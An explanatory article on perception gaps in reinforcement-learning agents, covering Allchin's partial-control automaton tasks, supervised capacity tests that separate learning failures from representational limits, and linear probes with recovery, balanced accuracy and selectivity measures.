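# Perception gaps in reinforcement-learning agents: hidden task state that a network could represent but did not learn to track

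## Hidden task state and the automaton test

A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to earn reward, has a perception gap when it fails to learn to track a state of its task that it never observes. The agent's neural network could represent that state, but after training no simple read-out recovers it from the network's internal activity above a stated threshold. Allchin (2026) named this failure in *When Does Reward Teach State?* and built a family of small artificial tasks for detecting it, in which the experimenter knows the true state at every step.

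Most of the direct evidence about perception gaps comes from a preprint that James Allchin, an independent researcher, first posted in July 2026 and has since revised. The code is public, but as of October 2026 no other group appears to have replicated the experiments. In a disclosure at the end of the preprint, Allchin credits GPT-5-series language models with help on the code, experimental design, hypotheses and mathematical claims. Allchin reports re-deriving the proofs by hand and checking every number against the outputs of the runs.

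The practical worry behind the work is that an agent may handle a customer-support procedure or a sequence of software calls well in training, then fail when the procedure runs longer or the inputs are noisier. Such an agent may have learned a shortcut that happened to earn reward, without keeping track of where it was in the procedure. Earlier demonstrations of this kind of failure inferred it from behavior and relied on an informal idea of what the "true" goal had been. When the experimenter can compute the task's state exactly, they can measure whether the network represents it.

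### Policies, states and memory

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and it sometimes receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into a choice of action, and its return is the total reward it collects over an episode. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return. It doesn't require the network to represent anything in particular, so the network learns to represent the task's state only if doing so helps the agent earn reward.

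"State" here means whatever about the present situation affects what happens next. Classic theory assumes that the environment gives the agent the full state. Rafiee (2024) explains in a doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta that in most cases of interest the environment supplies only part of it, and that the prevalent remedy is to train a large neural network and treat its internal activity as the state. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) point out in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* that the states deep reinforcement-learning agents construct may never become Markovian, meaning that they may omit something from the past that still affects the future. Allchin's tasks make one version of this shortfall measurable.

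Most of the experiments use a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a type of recurrent network. At each step, a GRU computes a new vector of numbers from the previous vector and the latest observation, and learned gates control how much of the previous vector is kept. Anything the agent remembers from early in an episode has to be carried in this vector. Engineers usually call the vector the network's "hidden state", but the hidden state of the task is a fact about the environment, which the vector may or may not record.

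For the task itself, Allchin uses a deterministic finite automaton, about the simplest machine that has a state at all. It consists of

- a finite set of states $Q$;
- an alphabet $\Sigma$ of symbols;
- a transition function $\delta$, which takes a state and a symbol and gives the next state;
- a start state $q_0$;
- a set $F$ of accepting states.

The automaton reads a string one symbol at a time. When it reads symbol $a$ in state $q$, it moves to state $\delta(q,a)$. It is deterministic because the same state and symbol always lead to the same next state. It accepts the string if it is in a state in $F$ when the string ends.

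Parity is the task that recurs most often. Its automaton has two states, Even and Odd, and two symbols, 0 and 1. It starts in Even. A 1 flips the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. Even is the only accepting state, so the automaton accepts exactly the strings with an even number of 1s.

### The partial-control environment

Automata normally classify strings they are given. Allchin turns this task into a control problem by letting the agent write part of the string. An episode lasts $T$ steps, and each step goes as follows.

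1. A random draw settles who emits the next symbol. With probability $p_{\text{control}}$ it is the agent, and otherwise it is the environment.
2. If the step belongs to the agent, its policy picks the symbol. If the step belongs to the environment, the environment picks one uniformly at random.
3. The automaton reads the symbol and moves: $q_{t+1} = \delta(q_t, a_t)$.

The agent sees every emitted symbol, whoever emitted it, as well as whether the current step is its own and how many steps remain. It never sees $q_t$ or the transition function. Its only reward comes after the last symbol, and is 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 if it is not.

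Partial control makes the test harder to pass without tracking the automaton's state. If the agent wrote the whole string, it could memorize one accepting string and output it every time (for parity, a row of zeros would do). When the environment picks half of the symbols at random, no memorized string is guaranteed to work, and on a task like parity the agent has to track the automaton's current state to choose its own symbols well.

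Here is a six-step parity episode, invented for illustration. The automaton begins in Even.

| Step | Who picks | Symbol | Number of 1s so far | Hidden state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | environment | 1 | 1 | Odd |
| 2 | agent | 0 | 1 | Odd |
| 3 | environment | 1 | 2 | Even |
| 4 | agent | 1 | 3 | Odd |
| 5 | environment | 0 | 3 | Odd |
| 6 | agent | 1 | 4 | Even |

The environment opens with a 1, which takes the automaton to Odd. The agent plays a 0, which leaves the state unchanged. A second random 1 returns the automaton to Even, the agent's 1 at step 4 sends it back to Odd, and the random 0 at step 5 leaves it there. The agent moves last and wins only if it plays a 1, but it can't observe the automaton's state. To choose correctly, it must have tracked the parity of the string 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, including the two symbols it picked itself. It plays a 1, which brings the count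 of 1s to four, so the automaton ends in Even and the reward is 1.

The agent's picks at steps 2 and 4 did not affect its chance of winning. The random draw at step 5 was equally likely to flip the parity or leave it unchanged, so the automaton had an even chance of being in Odd at the agent's last turn, whatever the agent had picked earlier. If the environment had controlled step 6, a 50/50 draw would have decided the episode. With $p_{\text{control}} = 0.5$, an agent that tracks parity perfectly therefore wins the half of its episodes in which it controls step 6 and, by chance, half of the rest, for a total of 75%. Random play wins 50%. An agent that has lost track of the parity also wins about 50%, because it can only guess on its last turn.

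### A state to compute, with nothing to estimate

The hidden automaton state is a deterministic function of what the agent has already seen. Starting from $q_0$, one applies $\delta$ to the first symbol, then to the second, and so on:

$$q_t = \delta(\ldots\delta(\delta(q_0, a_0), a_1)\ldots, a_{t-1}).$$

Anyone with the transition table could work out the state by hand, with certainty, after each symbol in an episode. Only the symbols that the environment has not yet drawn are uncertain.

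Most research on agents that cannot see the state deals with a harder case, in which the agent may lack the information to work out the state. The standard framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task as computing policies "under imperfect state information". For example, a robot with a poor sensor, standing in one of two corridors that look alike, may be unable to tell which one it is in. The best it can do is assign a probability to each and update them as evidence comes in. If a researcher then fails to find the robot's true position in its network, the cause could be the sensor.

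That explanation does not apply to Allchin's environment, where the symbols the agent has seen always determine the state. Tracking the state also takes little memory, since parity needs one bit and a counter with eleven states needs fewer than four. But the agent isn't given the transition function, and has to discover it, or an adequate substitute, from a single 0 or 1 at the end of each episode. Training episodes average 18 steps, and the agent chooses the symbol in about half of them, so it gets one bit of feedback for roughly nine choices mixed in with nine random draws.

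In research on "reward machines", automata that describe when a task gives reward, the agent either uses the automaton directly or infers one from experience to serve as its memory. Allchin instead withholds the automaton from the agent and reserves it for the experimenter. Because the experimenter knows the automaton, they can calculate the best achievable return exactly and train a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes the network's features as input) to predict the true state.

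### The tasks

The curated suite has fifteen tasks. Allchin kept a task only if random play does worse on it than the best possible play, since otherwise a good score would not be evidence of the agent's skill. That rule excluded a task that accepts any string containing 0010, because random symbols produce the pattern so reliably that no agent could do better.

| Task | Accepts if | States | Symbols |
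|---|---|---|---|
| parity | the number of 1s is even | 2 | 2 |
| mod_2 | the last bit is 0 | 2 | 2 |
| mod_k, for k = 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | the binary number is divisible by k | k | 2 |
| no_three_zeros | three 0s never occur in a row | 4 | 2 |
| ends_with_101 | the string ends in 101 | 4 | 2 |
| ends_with_1000 | the string ends in 1000 | 5 | 2 |
| workflow_api | the agent finishes an authenticate, fetch, submit path | 6 | 4 |
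| workflow_longrange | the agent latches a credential and submits it | 5 | 5 |
| workflow_reconcile | the running balance is 0 at the end | 5 | 3 |
| mined_div7 | the binary integer is divisible by 7 | 7 | 2 |
| mined_ean | the checksum of an EAN product code is valid | 20 | 10 |

The mod_k counters read the string as a binary number, most significant bit first, and keep its remainder on division by k. Adding a bit $b$ at the end of a binary number doubles the number and adds $b$, so the update is

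$$q \mapsto (2q + b) \bmod k.$$

In mod_5, the string 1, 0, 1, 1 moves the state from 0 to 1, then to 2, then to 0 (5 modulo 5), and then to 1. The string is eleven in binary, which leaves remainder 1, so the automaton rejects it. When k is odd, two different remainders stay different whatever bit comes next. The same is true of the states in parity. Automata in which no symbol sends two states to the same successor are called permutation automata, and Allchin uses this property as a warning sign before training.

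The state of mod_2 depends only on the last bit, because with k = 2 the term $2q$ vanishes and the new state is $b$. The name makes it easy to confuse with parity, which also has two states but depends on every bit. Parity accepts the string 1, 1 because it contains two 1s, while mod_2 rejects it because its last bit is 1 (the number three is odd). For the string 1, 0, parity rejects and mod_2 accepts.

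The two tasks also make very different demands on memory, even though their best and random scores are the same. When the agent controls half the steps, the best policy wins 75% of episodes on either task, and random play wins 50%. On mod_2 the best policy is to pick 0 on every turn, which requires no memory, but an agent needs the whole history to reach 75% on parity.

In ends_with_1000, the automaton's state records how much of the pattern the most recent symbols match: nothing, 1, 10, 100, or all of it. A wrong symbol can undo the match, and the pattern must end on the final step. The last four symbols are enough to determine the state, but the agent doesn't need it to choose well because it sees how many steps remain. It can pick 1 when four steps are left and 0 on each of the last three. Each of the four symbols then comes out right with probability 0.75, so the best possible success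 rate is 0.75^4, or about 0.32, compared with 1 in 16 for random play. A network can therefore represent the state even though the optimal policy doesn't need it, which makes probe results on such tasks harder to interpret.

The workflow tasks are small imitations of office software. In workflow_api the agent must authenticate, fetch and submit, and in workflow_longrange it must obtain a credential and submit it. In workflow_reconcile, which tracks a running balance, one of the three symbols is a hold action that leaves the state unchanged, so an agent that has brought the balance to zero can keep it there on its own turns. Even with the hold action, workflow_reconcile is a permutation automaton, like the counters.

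Allchin used an automaton-learning algorithm, rather than hand design, to reconstruct the two "mined" automata from labeled samples of checksum and divisibility rules like those used in deployed software. Besides the fifteen curated tasks, the preprint reports on 153 randomly generated automata, which test the warning sign on cases that were not used to formulate it.

### Training and testing

Most of the training uses two learning algorithms, A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimization). A2C makes a choice more likely if the episode then went better than a learned estimate had predicted, and less likely otherwise. Allchin deliberately chose it as a weak method. PPO reuses each batch of episodes for several rounds of updates, and clips each update to keep the policy close to the one that gathered the data.

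By default, the agent is a GRU with a memory vector of 128 numbers and about 63,000 adjustable parameters, and it controls each step with probability 0.5. Training episodes last 4 to 32 steps, with every length equally likely. PPO performs 6,000 updates on 64 episodes each, or about 384,000 episodes and 6.9 million steps per run. Allchin repeats most of the main experiments with five random seeds and some with three. The measurements use the network at the end of this fixed training budget, not a checkpoint chosen for its results.

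The agent is tested on episodes of 4 to 32 steps, the same range as in training, and on longer episodes of 33 to 64 and 65 to 128 steps. The longest are four times as long as the longest training episodes. A network that has learned the transition rule can apply it at step 100 as well as at step 10, but there is no reason to expect a habit fitted to short episodes to work on longer ones.

The comparison between A2C and PPO uses 32 episodes per update, half the usual number, for a total of about 192,000 episodes per run. A further set of A2C runs tests whether A2C, the weaker method, only needed more training. These runs keep the smaller batch but last 30,000 updates, or about 960,000 episodes.

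## Telling a perception gap from a representational limit

If no read-out finds the hidden automaton state in a trained agent's network, the cause may be a representational limit, meaning that the network could not hold the state however it was trained. It may also be a perception gap, meaning that the network could have held the state but did not learn to do so from reward. Examining the trained agent alone can't show which explanation is correct, because the state would be missing in either case.

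The claim that a network "can represent" a state may mean any of three things.

1. The state is expressible: some setting of the network's weights tracks it, whether or not any training method would find that setting.
2. The state is learnable from labels: training finds such a setting when each step comes with the correct state as a label.
3. The state is learned from reward: training finds such a setting from the reward alone.

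An experiment establishes a perception gap by showing that a network can learn a state from labels but the agent did not learn it from reward. A representational limit is a stronger claim, that the network cannot express the state at the required length. A network may also be able to express a state that training on labels fails to find. The experimenter then has no grounds for calling the agent's failure either a perception gap or a representational limit. Research on other kinds of network suggests that training often fails in this way.

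### The supervised capacity test

Allchin tests whether a state is learnable from labels by keeping the agent's architecture and removing the control problem.

1. Random play generates the episodes, so every symbol is a uniform random draw.
2. The automaton runs alongside and supplies its true state at each step.
3. Ordinary supervised training adjusts all of the network's weights so that it predicts the state from the symbols.
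4. The trained network predicts the states in new episodes, including some that are four times as long as the training episodes.

The labels carry far more information than the reward. In mod_11, each label identifies one of eleven states and so supplies up to 3.5 bits, which adds up to as many as 62 bits over an 18-step episode. The reward for the same episode supplies at most one bit. The extra information suits this test, which measures what the network can represent rather than how hard it is to learn from the reward. Random play also keeps the agent's habits from affecting the result. An agent that steers the automaton into the same one or two states most of the time would give a network little chance to learn about the others.

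The GRU, which reads the whole string, predicted the state with 1.00 accuracy, even on strings four times the training length. Its accuracy was perfect for every counter size in the mod_k family and about 1.0 on the 153 random automata. An LSTM, another gated recurrent network, did equally well on the 33 random automata that Allchin tested it on.

A second architecture receives only a window of recent symbols, eight by default, and its accuracy fell to chance on long episodes. Better training could not have fixed this. If two parity strings of equal length, longer than eight symbols, differ only in their first symbol, one leaves the automaton in Even and the other in Odd. The network receives the same eight symbols in both cases and must give the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong whatever its weights are. This is a representational limit, and it depends on the task as well as the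 network. A window of eight is enough for mod_2, whose state depends on the last symbol, and for ends_with_1000, whose state depends on the last four.

The third architecture was a plain transformer, which processes all the symbols in parallel and uses attention to combine information from different positions. Its accuracy on long parity strings was 0.54, close to chance. Unlike the window-limited network, it had access to the whole string, so missing input doesn't explain the failure.

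Allchin established the GRU's capacity before comparing A2C and PPO, and so counts a GRU agent's later shortfalls as failures of learning. On long mod_3 episodes, for example, PPO agents reached 0.75 of the best achievable success rate with a GRU, 0.55 with the window-limited network and 0.49 with the transformer. Only the GRU agents' shortfall can be classed as a learning failure. The window-limited agents could not have tracked the remainder however they were trained, and the transformer agents' score is ambiguous because the transformer has not passed a capacity test.

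This reasoning would fail if a network could represent the state when trained only to predict it, but not when it also had to choose actions. Allchin's experiments with a privileged auxiliary loss, which trains the agent on reward and state labels together, make that unlikely. On the harder counters, agents trained this way encode more of the state and earn more reward than agents trained on reward alone.

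### What a failed capacity test leaves open

A state is expressible if at least one setting of the weights lets the network track it. A single successful training run proves this, at least for the lengths tested, because it produces such a setting. A failed run is much weaker evidence that the state is not expressible, because the sample may have been too small, the training too short, the learning rate wrong or the starting weights unlucky. Ruling out every setting takes a mathematical argument, like the one about the eight-symbol window.

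The barcode task, mined_ean, is the clearest example in Allchin's own work. The EAN rule multiplies the digits of a product code alternately by 1 and 3 and requires the total to be divisible by 10. Checking a code digit by digit requires remembering the remainder when the running total is divided by 10, and which multiplier comes next. Ten remainders and two multipliers make 20 states. If the first multiplier is 1, a code that begins 7, 3 has a running total of 7 + 9 = 16, so the remainder is 6 and the next multiplier is 1. A 4 would then bring the remainder to 0.

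The checksum's transition table has 200 entries, one for each of ten digits in each of 20 states, compared with four for parity and 22 for mod_11. Allchin's default capacity test uses 10,000 labeled samples, which is 2,500 per entry for parity but only 50 for the checksum. With that many samples, the GRU underfit the checksum and did not learn to predict its state. With 104,000 samples, accuracy rose to 1.0 on both the training lengths and longer strings, so the earlier failure did not show that the network was too small to represent the automaton.

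After the agent has had plenty of practice at the task, trained on reward and without labels, the probe finds no trace of the checksum state in its network. The smaller test left open the possibility that the network was unable to represent that state. The larger test corrects this by showing that it can, so the agent's failure is a perception gap.

Sample size has had the same effect in supervised experiments. In *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*, Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026) trained networks to track permutations. Each input rearranges a few objects, and the network must report the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. With three objects, an LSTM's accuracy rose from 0.316 with 250 training samples to 1.000 with 10,000. With four objects, it rose from 0.368 with 3,000 samples to 1.000 with 50,000.

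The small samples did contain enough information, though. One of the new networks that Dubinin and colleagues designed, which mixes its memory within blocks of five numbers, reached an accuracy of 1.000 on three objects from 250 samples and on four objects from 3,000. The number of samples a capacity test needs therefore depends on the network as well as the automaton, so no fixed default is safe. A tester can keep adding data until accuracy stops rising, but even a plateau below 1.0 does not prove that the network cannot represent the state.

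Training details also matter. Dubinin and colleagues found that richer mixing of a network's memory lets it express more but makes it harder to train. They rescaled the network's gates to keep its memory from growing out of control, which greatly improved performance on a compression task. By their account, the rescaling did not change the range of solutions the network could express.

### Transformers and shortcuts

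Theory suggests that the transformer's 0.54 on parity does not reflect a representational limit. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that a transformer can track any finite automaton over a string of length $T$ with a number of layers that grows only as $\log T$.

The construction works with transitions instead of states, treating each symbol as a function that maps every state to its successor. One layer combines the functions of neighboring symbols into functions for pairs, the next combines pairs into fours, and so on, so 128 symbols need about seven layers. Parity needs only one layer, in which attention adds up the 1s at all earlier positions in parallel and the feedforward part converts the total to even or odd. Liu and colleagues call such solutions shortcuts because they use far fewer layers than there are symbols. These shortcuts compute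 the correct answer within the lengths they cover, unlike the reward-earning habits that are also called shortcuts in reinforcement learning.

Training on state labels can produce networks that track the state. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols labeled with the correct state at each position. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings from the same distribution. However, training was unstable and some runs lost accuracy partway through, so a tester who trained such a network only once could easily have recorded a failure.

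On longer parity strings, or strings with an unfamiliar share of 1s, the transformers' accuracy dropped, while an LSTM stayed perfect. Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformers count the 1s and learn which totals are even, so they fail on totals that were rare or absent in training. This would also explain Allchin's result, because training strings of at most 32 symbols never contain more than 32 1s, while a random string of 128 symbols contains about 64. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out intermediate states and to favor recent positions, the networks learned the step-by-step solution and handled longer strings. The 0.54 therefore describes one transformer under one training procedure.

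In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used a hard automaton whose states are the 120 permutations of five objects, and revealed the state at each position only with some probability. As these labels became sparser, the transformers could fail to find a good solution, although the sparsity did not affect what they could express. The LSTM remained accurate at every level of sparsity.

Terminal reward is even sparser feedback, so the transformer result fits the idea that a network can fail to learn a state it could learn when its training signal becomes sparser. The LSTM result complicates that idea for recurrent networks such as Allchin's GRU, because sparser labels did not harm the LSTM.

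In another test, Liu and colleagues trained networks on a counter modulo 4, with only one bit of feedback at each step, indicating whether the count was currently 0. The LSTM predicted that bit with 100% accuracy and the best transformer with 99.9%. Predicting it at every step in effect requires a network to follow the count. The reward would reveal the same bit if 0 were the accepting state, but Allchin's agents get such a bit only once per episode. The comparison suggests that the timing of the feedback matters more than its size. However, the two experiments differ in other ways, and neither group ran both kinds of training on the same network.

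### State-space models that miss solutions they can express

State-space models are recurrent networks built for speed. They update their memory vector $h$ by a multiplication and an addition,

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the current input. In a diagonal model, $A$ multiplies each number in the memory by a factor of its own, without mixing the numbers. The simplicity of this rule makes it possible to prove exactly what such a network can express. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, did so for tasks in which the network tracks a running product in a mathematical group, a set of operations that can all be undone.

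Whether a single layer can track a state depends on whether the order of the inputs matters. It can track parity, or a running sum modulo 60, because the total is the same in any order. It can't track permutations of three objects over sequences of unlimited length, because swapping two objects and then rotating all three gives a different arrangement from rotating and then swapping. Each additional layer extends what the network can track, and two layers are enough for permutations of three objects.

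Shakerinava and colleagues wrote out the solution. The first layer stores a number that is 1 or −1 and flips at every swap. The second layer stores an angle that turns by 120 degrees at every rotation, in a direction set by the sign in the first layer. The task resembles Allchin's mod_3, in which the symbol 0 exchanges the remainders 1 and 2, and the symbol 1 exchanges 0 and 1. Together the two exchanges generate all six permutations of three things, although the mod_3 counter has to keep only the current remainder.

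Shakerinava and colleagues trained the networks on strings whose length grew gradually from 2 to 60, giving the correct answer at every step. They then recorded the longest string, from 100 symbols up to 1,000, on which accuracy exceeded 90%. They searched over memory sizes and learning rates and kept the best of three seeds. The three state-space models below differ mainly in the factors they allow. Mamba's lie between 0 and 1, Negative Mamba's may also be negative, and AUSSM's are rotations in the complex plane.

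| Network | Task | Can it express a solution for any length? | Longest length passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, one layer | parity | no | none |
| Negative Mamba, one layer | parity | yes | 1,000 |
| AUSSM, one layer | permutations of three objects | no | none |
| AUSSM, two layers | permutations of three objects | yes | none |
| AUSSM, one layer | sum modulo 60 | yes | 240 |
| AUSSM, two layers | sum modulo 60 | yes | none |
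| Ordinary recurrent network, one layer | permutations of three objects | yes | 1,000 |
| Ordinary recurrent network, one layer | sum modulo 60 | yes | none |

Five of these networks never passed at length 100, and a capacity test alone would not distinguish between them, but only two of the failures are representational limits. The two-layer AUSSM could represent a solution to the permutation task. When Shakerinava and colleagues started training close enough to the solution they had written out, the network learned the task and tracked strings at least four times as long as those in training. It never learned the task from ordinary starting weights. On the sum modulo 60, the two-layer AUSSM did worse than the one-layer version, although an extra layer can't reduce what a network can express.

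The last row is closest to Allchin's setting, because an ordinary recurrent network, such as a GRU, faces no known theoretical barrier on any of these tasks. The network still failed on the sum modulo 60. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the failure to the large number of states and say that longer training or different settings might have worked, as more data did for the checksum.

### Tracking that lasts for a limited length

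Passing a test also shows only that a model can track state up to the longest string tested. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, trained a one-layer Negative Mamba that still tracked permutations of three objects at length 100. According to Shakerinava and colleagues' theorem, no one-layer diagonal model can do this over unlimited lengths. Both results can be true because an approximate solution can work for 100 steps and fail later.

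Chung and colleagues explain why such solutions break down. Their argument covers all affine networks, meaning those whose update multiplies the memory and adds to it by amounts that depend on the input but not on the memory itself. Let $c_g$ be the memory vector that stands for state $g$, and take a string that returns every state to itself, such as 1, 1 in parity. The combined update over that string has the form $F(h) = Ah + b$, and a perfect tracker must satisfy $F(c_g) = c_g$ for every state. Subtracting this equation for two states $g$ and $g'$ gives

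$$A(c_g - c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'}.$$

The update therefore leaves the difference between any two states unchanged. It must also leave unchanged any error $\delta$ that lies along such a difference, so that $F(c_g + \delta) = c_g + \delta$. A network that could shrink the error would also shrink the distance between its states. Real networks add a small new error on each pass, and if these errors tend in the same direction, they add up until one state's memory vectors overlap with another's. A network whose update depends on its current memory can avoid this because it can pull nearby vectors back toward each state separately.

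The experiments trained networks on strings of up to 60 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Two recurrent networks with memory-dependent updates handled strings of up to 1,000 symbols on parity, counting modulo 6 and permutations of three objects. Every affine network failed at shorter lengths on at least one of these tasks. A one-layer Mamba-3, a recent state-space model, handled up to 200 symbols on parity and 100 on counting modulo 6, and it never learned the permutations. One two-layer affine network handled up to 1,000 symbols on the permutations, but only 700 on parity and 400 on counting modulo 6. These are the best results across seeds and settings, so they overstate what a typical run achieves.

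Chung and colleagues could also predict when an affine network would lose track of the state. They divided the spread of the memory vectors for one state by the distance between the two closest states, and noted when this ratio first exceeded one half. Across networks trained on the permutation task, that time correlated with the longest length the network passed (r = 0.87 on logarithmic scales).

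Parity is a poor test of this kind of stability. Reading a 1 can flip the sign of an error without enlarging it, so the network may keep answering correctly despite the error. Several affine networks reached 1,000 on parity for that reason. A perfect score on long parity strings would therefore be weak evidence by itself for the GRU's capacity, and Allchin's results on the larger counters, the checksum and the random automata are stronger evidence.

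A GRU's gates depend on its current memory, so it is among the networks that can correct errors, although Chung and colleagues tested a simplified gated network, not a GRU. Allchin's capacity results extend to strings of 128 symbols, and the probe data come from episodes of 16, 32 and 64 symbols. If a reward-trained GRU loses track of the state in these episodes, the same architecture could have tracked it with different weights.

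## How a linear probe reads the automaton state

Allchin tests what a GRU has learned from reward by freezing the trained network and fitting a linear probe to predict the automaton's true state from the network's internal activity. A capacity test instead measures what a GRU can learn from labels.

1. The experimenter takes the network as it stands at the end of training and freezes its weights.
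2. The frozen agent plays fresh episodes of 16, 32 and 64 steps.
3. At every step, the experimenter records the network's features (the numbers it passes to its final layer, which chooses the symbol) together with the automaton's true state.
4. The experimenter puts 70% of the episodes in a training set and the other 30% in a test set.
5. A linear classifier learns to predict the state from the features, using the training episodes only.
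6. The classifier then predicts the state at each step of the test episodes. The share it gets right is its held-out accuracy.

For each state $g$, the classifier computes a score from the feature vector $h$,

$$s_g = w_g \cdot h + b_g,$$

and names the state with the highest score. Fitting it means choosing the weights $w_g$ and the offsets $b_g$. With eleven states and 128 features, the size of the default GRU's memory vector, that makes 11 × 129 = 1,419 numbers, or about 2% as many as the agent has.

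The classifier is deliberately weak. The symbols always determine the state, so a network that stored the whole string would, in a sense, contain the state too. A powerful classifier could compute parity from the stored string, so its success would not show that the agent had computed it. A linear classifier could barely beat guessing from the stored string, because whether one more 1 makes the total even or odd depends on all the other symbols. It does well only if the network has already done most of the computation.

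In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) use a photograph of a lion to show that information can be present without being in a usable form. A printout of the file's raw bytes contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the picture. They also note that fitting a linear classifier with the standard loss is a convex problem, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Unlucky starting weights therefore can't explain a failed probe of this kind, though they can spoil a capacity test.

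### Why the split is by episode

A GRU carries much of its memory from one step to the next, so its features at step 40 of an episode tend to resemble those at step 41. The automaton's state often stays the same too (in parity, every 0 leaves it unchanged). If the experimenter randomly assigned individual steps, rather than whole episodes, to the training and test sets, a 70/30 split would leave about 91% of test steps with at least one immediate neighbor in the training set. The probe could then score well by matching test steps to their neighbors, even if nothing it learned carried over to new episodes.

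That leak would inflate the probe's accuracy and could hide a perception gap. Allchin first split the data by step, then switched to splitting by whole episodes. The switch changed individual results by at most 0.02 and altered the classification of 2 of the 153 random automata, so the leak had had little effect.

The mix of episode lengths also affects the probe's score. If each length contributes the same number of episodes, about 29% of the steps come after step 32, past the longest training episode. If an agent tracked the state perfectly for 32 steps and then lost it, the probe could still read the state on the other 71%. A very low score therefore means that the probe often misreads the state within the first 32 steps too.

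### From accuracy to recovery

Accuracy alone is hard to interpret because some states are more common than others. If the automaton is in one state 60% of the time, a probe that always names that state is right 60% of the time without reading anything from the network. Allchin therefore subtracts the accuracy of this strategy. With $\text{acc}$ for the probe's held-out accuracy and $\text{maj}$ for the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent state,

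$$\text{probe gap} = \text{acc} - \text{maj}, \qquad \text{recovery} = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{maj}}{1 - \text{maj}}.$$

Recovery is the probe gap divided by the largest possible gap, which a perfect probe would achieve. It is 0 when the probe does no better than guessing the most frequent state and 1 when the probe is always right.

In a hypothetical automaton with five states, the most frequent state occurs on 25% of the test steps. A probe predicts the correct state on 55% of the steps, so its probe gap is 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. A perfect probe would have a gap of 0.75, so recovery is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40, or 40% of the possible improvement over always guessing the most frequent state.

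The same probe gap can correspond to different recoveries on different tasks. In the table below, every probe has a gap of 0.20, and each automaton visits its states equally often.

| Task | States | Accuracy of guessing | Largest possible gap | Recovery at a gap of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parity | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| mod_3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| mod_5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
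| mod_11 | 11 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.22 |

A gap of 0.20 on parity is thus nearly twice as large a share of what is possible as the same gap on mod_11.

In practice, the agent does not visit the remainders equally often, because its actions affect which ones occur. Allchin's PPO agents had a mean probe gap of 0.24 on mod_5 and a recovery of 0.48. Dividing the gap by the recovery gives a largest possible gap of about 0.50, so the most frequent remainder must have occurred on roughly half of the steps, compared with about a fifth under random play.

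An agent's skill can lower its probe gap. An agent that always picks 0 on mod_2 keeps the automaton in its accepting state 75% of the time, so no probe can have a gap above 0.25, however easy the state is to read. Recovery corrects for this, but when one state dominates, it depends on the few steps spent in the other states.

### Balanced accuracy

Recovery still gives frequent states more weight than rare ones. Suppose a five-state automaton is in state A for 60% of an agent's steps, in state B for 30%, and in one of the other three states for the remaining 10%. A probe that always identifies A and B correctly but never predicts the other three has an accuracy of 0.90. Its probe gap is 0.30 and its recovery is 0.75, which looks good even though the probe misses three of the five states.

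Balanced accuracy shows the problem because it averages the probe's accuracy on each state, counting every state equally. In this example it is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.40, against 0.20 for a probe that always gives the same answer. Allchin reports it alongside the probe gap so that an agent's habit of staying in a few states isn't mistaken for a good representation of all of them. Another remedy is to probe the network on strings from random play.

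### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also score well because it has memorized its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, and Allchin adopts it. They studied ELMo, a language network that turns each word in a sentence into a vector, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its vector.

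For the control task, Hewitt and Liang replaced the real part-of-speech labels with random ones. They gave each word in the vocabulary one random label and used it wherever that word appeared, so "dog" might be labeled an adverb in every sentence. They kept each part of speech about as common as in the real data. Since the random labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

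The probes had nearly the same accuracy on the real task but very different selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. When the task was to find the word each word depends on grammatically, the larger probe scored 93.0% on the control task and 92.3% on the real one.

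High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeded by memorizing which label goes with each familiar input. Splitting the data by episode does not rule this out, because the same short runs of symbols appear in both the training and test episodes.

Allchin does not describe how the control labels for the automaton tasks were made, and Hewitt and Liang's method would not carry over directly. Their vocabulary had thousands of words, while most of the automata read only two or three symbols. If 0 and 1 each had a fixed random label, the probe could learn the control task perfectly from any network that encoded the latest symbol. Selectivity would then be zero or negative even for an agent that tracked the state without error. Assigning a random label to each short pattern of recent symbols would be a closer equivalent.

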